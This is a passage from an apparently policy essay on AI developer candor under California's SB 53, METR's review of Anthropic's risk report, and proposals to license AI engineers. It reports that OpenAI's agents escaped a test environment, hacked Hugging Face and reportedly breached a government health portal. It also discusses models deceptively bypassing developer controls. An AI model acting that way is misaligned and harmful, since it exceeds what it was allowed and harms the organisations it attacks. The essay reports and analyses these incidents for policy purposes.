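However, each company writes its own framework and can change it at any time, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company could therefore legally drop a promise to pause. It could also make its strongest promises in a separate voluntary policy, which this rule would not cover.

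SB 53 answers the five questions more fully than any oath or declaration does.

| | Ban on misleading statements | Reports on risk | Reports on incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| What must they say? | Nothing, but what they do say must not mislead | Summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk | What happened, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use |
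| To whom? | Anyone they address | The public, for released models; the state's Office of Emergency Services, for internal use | The Office of Emergency Services |
| When? | Whenever they speak | On release; for internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| What follows if they don't? | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |

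Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, according to McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm. The National Law Review adds that private citizens cannot sue for noncompliance and that the penalties apply to large developers. A smaller developer that lied about catastrophic risk would therefore break the law but owe no fine under it. Even for a large developer with annual revenue just over $500 million, the maximum fine is about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

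The public sees only part of what companies report. Officials can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor and other agencies but must first consider trade secrets and security, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary with the names removed.

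All these duties fall on companies. A chief executive giving an interview probably speaks for the developer, so a misleading answer about catastrophic risk could violate the ban. SB 53 doesn't require researchers to post their personal opinions, and a researcher who does so is not speaking for the developer.

### Models and incidents outside the law

The ban applies only to statements about frontier models, which the law defines using a threshold of 10^26 computing operations that already excludes some important systems. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. However, the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model just under the threshold after its first training run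 can cross it afterwards.

A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training one model above SB 53's compute threshold, but the law's ban on false statements still doesn't cover its smaller models. If such a company released a second model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, it could falsely tell the public that the model is useless for making weapons without breaking SB 53, and it would not have to publish a risk report on the model. Consumer law might still apply to the lie. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, and it would be sensible to add a test based on what a model can do.

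SB 53 also did not cover OpenAI's July hack, the incident that did most to raise public alarm. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this omission a mistake. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), reportable incidents mostly involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures somebody. A model that deceptively bypasses its developer's controls outside testing also counts, but only if it significantly increases catastrophic risk. So an AI system can break into another company's computers without triggering a report, provided nobody gets hurt and it did not deceive its developer.

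The attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, still describes California as at the beginning of implementation. It argues that the state has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that officials hear enough about serious incidents. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.)

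New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both provisions improve on California's SB 53, although the fine would still be small for a company of OpenAI's size.

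### METR's review of Anthropic as a test case

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. One section covered the danger that AI would speed up AI research too much for people to keep control. Anthropic thought this might start to become a problem after "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" (quoted in SiliconANGLE), and concluded that it had not reached that point.

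The evaluator METR read a private version of Anthropic's report and found that the public one understated how much AI had sped up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic wrote publicly that the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

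METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but added that those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR said it looked as though the threshold "has already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

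To prove that Anthropic violated SB 53, the attorney general would first have to show that the law covered the statement. Anthropic would have to be a large frontier developer, and the statement would have to concern catastrophic risk from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or the management of that risk. A court could reasonably treat the sentence about the speed of research as a statement about catastrophic risk, even though it does not mention catastrophe, because it was part of an argument that the risk was low.

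The attorney general would have to show that the sentence was false or misleading. If the true factor was 1.97, the sentence was literally true, and the case would rest on what Anthropic left out. Readers of the public version did not learn that the company thought it might already have passed a factor of two. In its defense, Anthropic told the public that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported at the time that the company saw signs of acceleration, so the public version did not hide the trend.

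Even the definition of the factor leaves room for honest disagreement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Brinsa reports that factors of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them, and that they attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI. At that share, if the pace doubled, AI alone raised it by a factor of 1.8, below the threshold. If the pace tripled, AI alone raised it by a factor of 2.6, well above the threshold. Whether the company passed the threshold therefore depends on which estimate is right and on whether the threshold counts every cause of the speed-up or only AI. The estimates are also for October, and Anthropic made its statement in August.

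The misleading part would also have to be material. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measure of speed, but it matters a good deal if a company has said it would start to worry at 2. METR's agreement that the risk was low would help Anthropic argue that it was not material.

Finally, the good-faith exception would have to fail. Anthropic's private central estimate was below two, which supports its public sentence. It also gave METR the private version and let METR publish the criticism, which would be odd if it were trying to conceal the difference. An investigator would still want to know why the public version left out the words "it seems plausible". The exception would almost certainly fail if internal messages showed that staff removed them to avoid alarming investors before the share sale, but it would probably hold if staff thought the central estimate was a fairer summary.

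The public evidence does not establish a breach, and outsiders can't investigate much further. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". When a company redacts a document that SB 53 requires, it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the original for five years, so the attorney general could check whether the reason was genuine. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full METR report.

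### Whether liability rewards silence

The main objection to a ban on misleading statements is that a cautious lawyer will respond by advising executives to say as little as possible. A company that refuses to discuss catastrophic risk cannot mislead anyone about it. Similarly, if Anthropic had published nothing about the speed of its research, nobody could have accused the company of understating that speed.

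A lawsuit filed on November 12, 2026, gives executives another reason to keep quiet. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Like Kasky, they are suing under the Unfair Competition Law.

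The complaint's opening argument is about the companies' conduct and does not depend on any broken pledge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. As of November 13, no court had ruled on the allegations and no defendant had responded.

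The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' candor. "Defendants have been frank about where this leaves us as a society," they write in the complaint. Their examples include Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) reports the accusation that the companies *knowingly* built technology that could be catastrophic. An executive's public warning is good evidence of knowledge, so executives who read the complaint might well stop giving estimates.

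But milder language did not keep Meta out of the lawsuit. The complaint quotes a passage in which Mark Zuckerberg gave no odds of disaster and mentioned only concerns, such as misuse for cyberattacks and the need for humanity to keep control of superintelligence. SB 53 also discourages candor less than the objection assumes. An executive who believes on reasonable grounds that the risk is 25 percent can say so without violating the statute. The ban threatens an executive who believes that and tells the public the risk is negligible, and if that executive stops talking, the public loses only a false reassurance.

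SB 53 does not let large companies stay completely silent. When they release a frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks and of the results. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The ban on misleading statements applies to these documents even if a company says nothing to reporters.

This reply works well for test results but poorly for beliefs. The company chooses its own methods and thresholds, and it could accurately report a "low" risk rating even if a third of the assessors privately thought the risk was high. The legislature could fix this by requiring each report to include the range of the assessors' estimates, without their names.

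Such a rule might run into the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. The court ruled that the law probably compelled companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. Companies would surely make the same argument about estimates of extinction risk. California could answer that it was asking about product safety, and that courts have long accepted compulsory safety warnings. That answer is fairly good for a model already on sale, but weaker for a forecast about a model nobody has built yet.

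## Licensing AI engineers as the alternative to an oath

No authority can take away an individual researcher's right to work on AI, although California can fine an AI company that misleads the public about catastrophic risk. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) counted the lack of such a sanction among four reasons to expect less from ethical principles in AI than in medicine. By then, at least 84 groups had published statements of AI principles, and many had chosen principles close to the four classic ones of medical ethics, though medicine has never relied on its principles alone.

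### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Doctors share the aim of protecting their patients' health and have legal duties to them, but AI developers have nobody in the patient's position. Their companies' main duties are to shareholders, so a developer who wants to put the public first has to argue with managers who want to cut costs or release sooner. This has hardly changed since 2019. Employees of the leading companies complained of competitive pressure in their July 2026 letter, and Anthropic now has public shareholders too. Catastrophic risk is a partial exception. An AI that killed everyone would also kill its developers, so they and the public share an interest in preventing that, even if they disagree about how likely it is.

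Medicine also has a long history of learning from its scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the United States tightened its research rules after the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt found no comparable turning point in AI. The summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, may be one. Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, adds that the company's agents reportedly breached an Australian government health portal and tried to hack the US Education Department's website. So far the main responses have been letters and company pledges, which give individual researchers no new duties.

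The field has changed most in how it turns principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees and decided cases to help doctors work out what "respect for autonomy" means for a particular patient. In 2019, AI developers had to interpret words like "fairness" for themselves. Frontier AI companies now test their models against written thresholds for danger and let outsiders check some of the results, but these are not the proven methods Mittelstadt asked for. Anthropic believed it had not reached one of the thresholds it had written, while METR thought it might already have crossed it.

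Finally, a negligent doctor can be sued and lose the right to practise, while an AI developer who breaks the ACM code can at worst lose a membership. California and New York have since made AI companies more accountable, but individual developers are about as accountable as before. The weak penalties matter because, according to an analysis of many studies that Mittelstadt cites, a code has no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless organizations enforce it and build it into their culture.

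Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. He thought it odd that society licenses doctors and lawyers but not the people who build machines to do parts of their jobs.

### Sharma's proposal

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes requiring a licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. Sharma would exempt academic research and open-source work, reasoning that a scientist who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

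That exemption makes sense for most of the harms Sharma discusses, such as bias and chatbots that encourage suicide, but not for catastrophic risk. The models that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, and a company's most dangerous model may be one it uses only for its own research. A licensing law meant to prevent catastrophes would have to cover anyone who trains or tests a frontier model, whether or not the company sells it.

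Congress would create a federal board to issue the licences. States license most professions, but the federal government already licenses pilots and the operators of nuclear reactors. The board would include members of the public, and Sharma suggests practising AI engineers hold no more than half the seats. The board would decide which tasks need a licence; training a model obviously would, but compiling the data might not. Applicants would need standardized training and proof of competence. Sharma also wants AI degrees to include courses on safety and ethics, which few now require.

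The board and professional associations would then write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model is the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years on it, reviewing research, testing draft criteria and inviting public comment. Her description of the ACM code as "threadbare" by comparison is fair, but six years is a long time in AI, given that ChatGPT came out only four years ago.

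Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer who broke the standards. A tribunal would investigate, hold a hearing if necessary, and impose anything from a reprimand to the loss of the licence. Congress could give enforcement to a separate agency, such as the FTC, in case engineers were too lenient with one another.

People harmed by an AI system could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never been the engineer's customers. In a malpractice case, the jury decides whether the defendant departed from the customary practice of the profession, and expert witnesses testify about what that practice is. According to Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*, US courts have almost universally refused to hold software engineers to this standard. Sharma expects a licence with binding standards to change that. An engineer who followed a respectable minority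 view would not be liable. Employers would probably pay for the malpractice insurance, so they would have a reason not to give orders that invite claims.

The licence would also help an engineer refuse an order. If a manager wanted to release a model before the engineer had finished the required safety tests, the engineer could answer that obeying would be malpractice, and would not have to resign. Strümke and colleagues wanted this protection, but its strength depends on the standards behind the licence. The engineer has a strong case if the standards require particular tests, but if they only require "due care", the manager can find somebody who thinks the tests already done are enough.

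Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI* reports that David Evan Harris, a policy adviser, mentioned the proposal at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing. In October 2026, after the hacks, Sharma told Gosier that she had not expected rogue AI "to be this soon". She repeated that engineers should be able to dissent without resigning, but said that professionalizing the field was "not a quick fix, like passing a law that AI engineers need licenses". She said engineers first need chances to meet, share information and build common knowledge, because that is how professions develop.

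The history of software licensing suggests she is right. Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). NSPE, two IEEE groups and the Texas licensing board later developed a national exam, which opened in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs engineering exams for US licensing boards, reports that 81 people took it in its first five sittings. NCEES discontinued the exam after April 2019. According to IEEE-USA, one obstacle was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam for which many good software engineers had never trained. Most of them also had little reason to seek a licence, since they could work without one. Making the licence compulsory would have led more people to take the exam, but it would not have made the exam more relevant to their work.

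### Whether a licence would make researchers candid

Sharma wants engineers to share information about serious dangers with other companies, as airlines do about safety incidents, and thinks engineers and their regulators could then warn the public better. She does not propose requiring engineers to tell the public what they believe about catastrophic risk. Malpractice law might even protect researchers who keep their estimates of that risk private, because if hardly anyone publishes one, not publishing is the customary practice.

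A licensing board would therefore have to write the duty down. It could renew licences each January only for people who had published an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. That rule would settle all five questions and, unlike an oath, would apply to researchers who think the risk is tiny. Because a federal board is part of the government, companies or engineers would probably challenge the rule under the First Amendment.

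A professional body can also establish who is responsible when everyone blames someone else. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistakes. He argued that each engineer answered only for his own part, but the professional conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it.

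An AI board could apply the same rule to candor. The Montreal Declaration requires people to report errors but does not specify who. If a licensed engineer had to approve every frontier model, that engineer would have to report them and could not assume that the legal department had done so. The Hyatt case is less encouraging, since the committee acted only after the deaths.

A licensing board could do more for people who speak up than IEEE did for Salvador Castro. One of IEEE's societies supported him, but only after his employer had fired him. If managers also needed a licence, those who punished a subordinate for an honest warning could lose their careers. A board might also have helped in the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026. It could have examined in private what they told METR and then ruled publicly on whether they had acted properly.

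But professions have often looked after their own members first. North Carolina's dental board, controlled by practising dentists, tried to stop non-dentists from selling teeth whitening until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 2015. State medical boards, by contrast, do too little. Sharma quotes a complaint that discipline in the professions is "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated", and blames small budgets for much of the problem.

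A board of AI engineers would have an even stronger motive for silence. Frightening estimates could lead to laws that shrink the whole industry, so a colleague's candor would hurt every member. Engineers should therefore not have a majority on any panel that hears complaints about false reassurance. Sharma's proposals for public members and outside enforcement would help, provided the public members knew enough to challenge the engineers.

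### Objections to a licence

A licensing exam needs agreed knowledge to test, and researchers do not agree on how to make advanced AI safe. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, found "little agreement" even on what duties the builders of AI owe the public. For now, he prefers strict liability, which makes builders pay for any harm their system causes, however careful they were.

Sharma replies that a young field needs a profession in order to mature. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing why they work, and a profession can forbid its worst practices before it agrees on the best ones. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how they would fare. Reviewers found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested the tools. A licensing exam could have covered those errors, but it could not certify that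 somebody knows how to control a superintelligence.

Candor is easier to require than safety because a licensing board can make engineers say what they think without first settling whether the risk is 1 percent or 10 percent. The board could also discipline engineers for false reassurance before anyone is hurt. Malpractice and strict liability apply only after harm has occurred, and they would be useless after human extinction because no one would be left to sue.

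Research might also move abroad. Sharma herself says that Chinese companies are producing comparably powerful models and that the United States will not slow down without an agreement that includes its rivals. Congress could require a licensed engineer's approval for every frontier model sold in the United States, wherever the company trained it. That would cover foreign companies that want American customers, but not a laboratory that only uses its model internally. The risk of relocation is a much stronger objection to rules that forbid or delay research than to a duty of candor, because few companies would move a laboratory to another country just to free their staff from having to disclose their fears.

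Executives are a harder problem for licensing because they set a company's strategy and decide how fast it moves, and many of them are not engineers. Mittelstadt, who supports licensing, warned in the same paper that codes for individuals can divert attention from the organizations and business models that constrain those individuals.

The usual reply is that an executive cannot release a model if no engineer will sign for it. Requiring a signature gives engineers a veto over particular acts, but it does not make the executive candid, which a broader licence might. NSPE wants to hold everyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety to the standards of engineering licensure, and "oversees" could include a chief executive. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who would gain status and perhaps work from such a rule, but the wording is sensible. If Congress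 thought it absurd to make a chief executive sit an engineering exam, it could apply the duty of candor to executives directly and require the exam only of engineers.

The hardest objection to licensing may be that AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. A licence protects an engineer who refuses an order, because every qualified replacement must refuse too. If the replacement is an AI model, the manager no longer needs a licensed human. The person who approves the work may also be unable to check it. If AI agents write 50,000 lines of code in a day and the responsible engineer can carefully read only 2,000, the engineer's signature would cover 48,000 lines that nobody has read.

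The law could deal with replacement by requiring a human licence holder to approve each large training run and each release, so that a company could automate the coding but not the approval. The reading problem is worse, and the Hyatt rule alone will not solve it, because making an engineer responsible for 48,000 unread lines does not ensure that anyone reads them. The standards would have to specify which tests can substitute for reading and require the engineer to disclose what no person had reviewed. Disclosure would at least prevent the engineer's signature from implying a full review. As companies automate more of their research, fewer people will understand what their systems can do, and the public will depend more on those few to speak up.

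Licensing also keeps people out of occupations, and critics think many of the requirements protect incomes more than customers. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations. On average, cosmetologists need ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise*, the licensing scholar Rebecca Allensworth says that lawyers dislike cheap contracts written by bots partly because they undercut lawyers' income. Engineers at the largest AI companies could similarly write a licensing exam that only people with their training could pass.

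Sharma answers that even harsh critics of licensing accept it where customers cannot judge the quality of the work, and few customers can judge an AI model. She also argues that licensing engineers is better for competition than licensing companies, because engineers can take their licences with them and start rival firms. This is plausible for a small company making medical software but less convincing at the frontier, where a new company needs enormous computing power as well as a licence. But a licence for frontier work would apply to relatively few people, most of whom already have advanced training, so it would probably exclude fewer newcomers than a licence for everyone who builds a commercial chatbot.

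### What an oath adds, and whether it can come first

Dutch bankers have both an oath and a tribunal, so the two can work together. A tribunal can fairly punish only what it can define and prove, so its rules will set a minimum, and an oath can require more. Someone who had sworn never to give false comfort would know that a single true but empty remark to a reporter broke the oath, even though no tribunal would take away a licence for it.

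An oath can also cover people outside the licensing system, such as academics and retired researchers. Such oaths are usually not made to anyone in particular, but people could make them to the licensing board.

Whether an oath can lead to a licence depends mostly on the institutions its supporters build around it. Strümke and colleagues think developers must agree on core values before each country can set up a certification system. Writing a shared oath would be one way to reach that agreement. Sharma describes a similar path in older professions, which typically began with degree programs, then formed associations that wrote codes, and then won compulsory licences.

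An oath with a public register of signers and a body that collected their estimates and heard complaints would amount to a small trial of a licensing board. After three or four years, the organizers would know how many researchers had asked to withhold evidence, which questions had produced useless answers, and whether employers had punished anyone for being frank. Congress could then copy the rules that had worked, whereas it would learn almost nothing from an oath that people only sign on a website.

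Medicine's history suggests that an oath alone does not ensure competent practice. In the mid-nineteenth century, when the Hippocratic Oath was more than two thousand years old, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and trained surgeons who dropped their instruments kept using them without sterilizing them. According to Sharma, American doctors sought strict licensing because they faced a flood of malpractice suits and the public had a low opinion of them.

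A voluntary pledge can delay legislation. Mittelstadt observed that when companies and developers commit to ethical principles, they give policymakers a reason not to regulate. To guard against this, an AI oath could include a sentence in which its signers ask for compulsory licensing. Politicians could then hardly cite the oath as proof that licensing was unnecessary.
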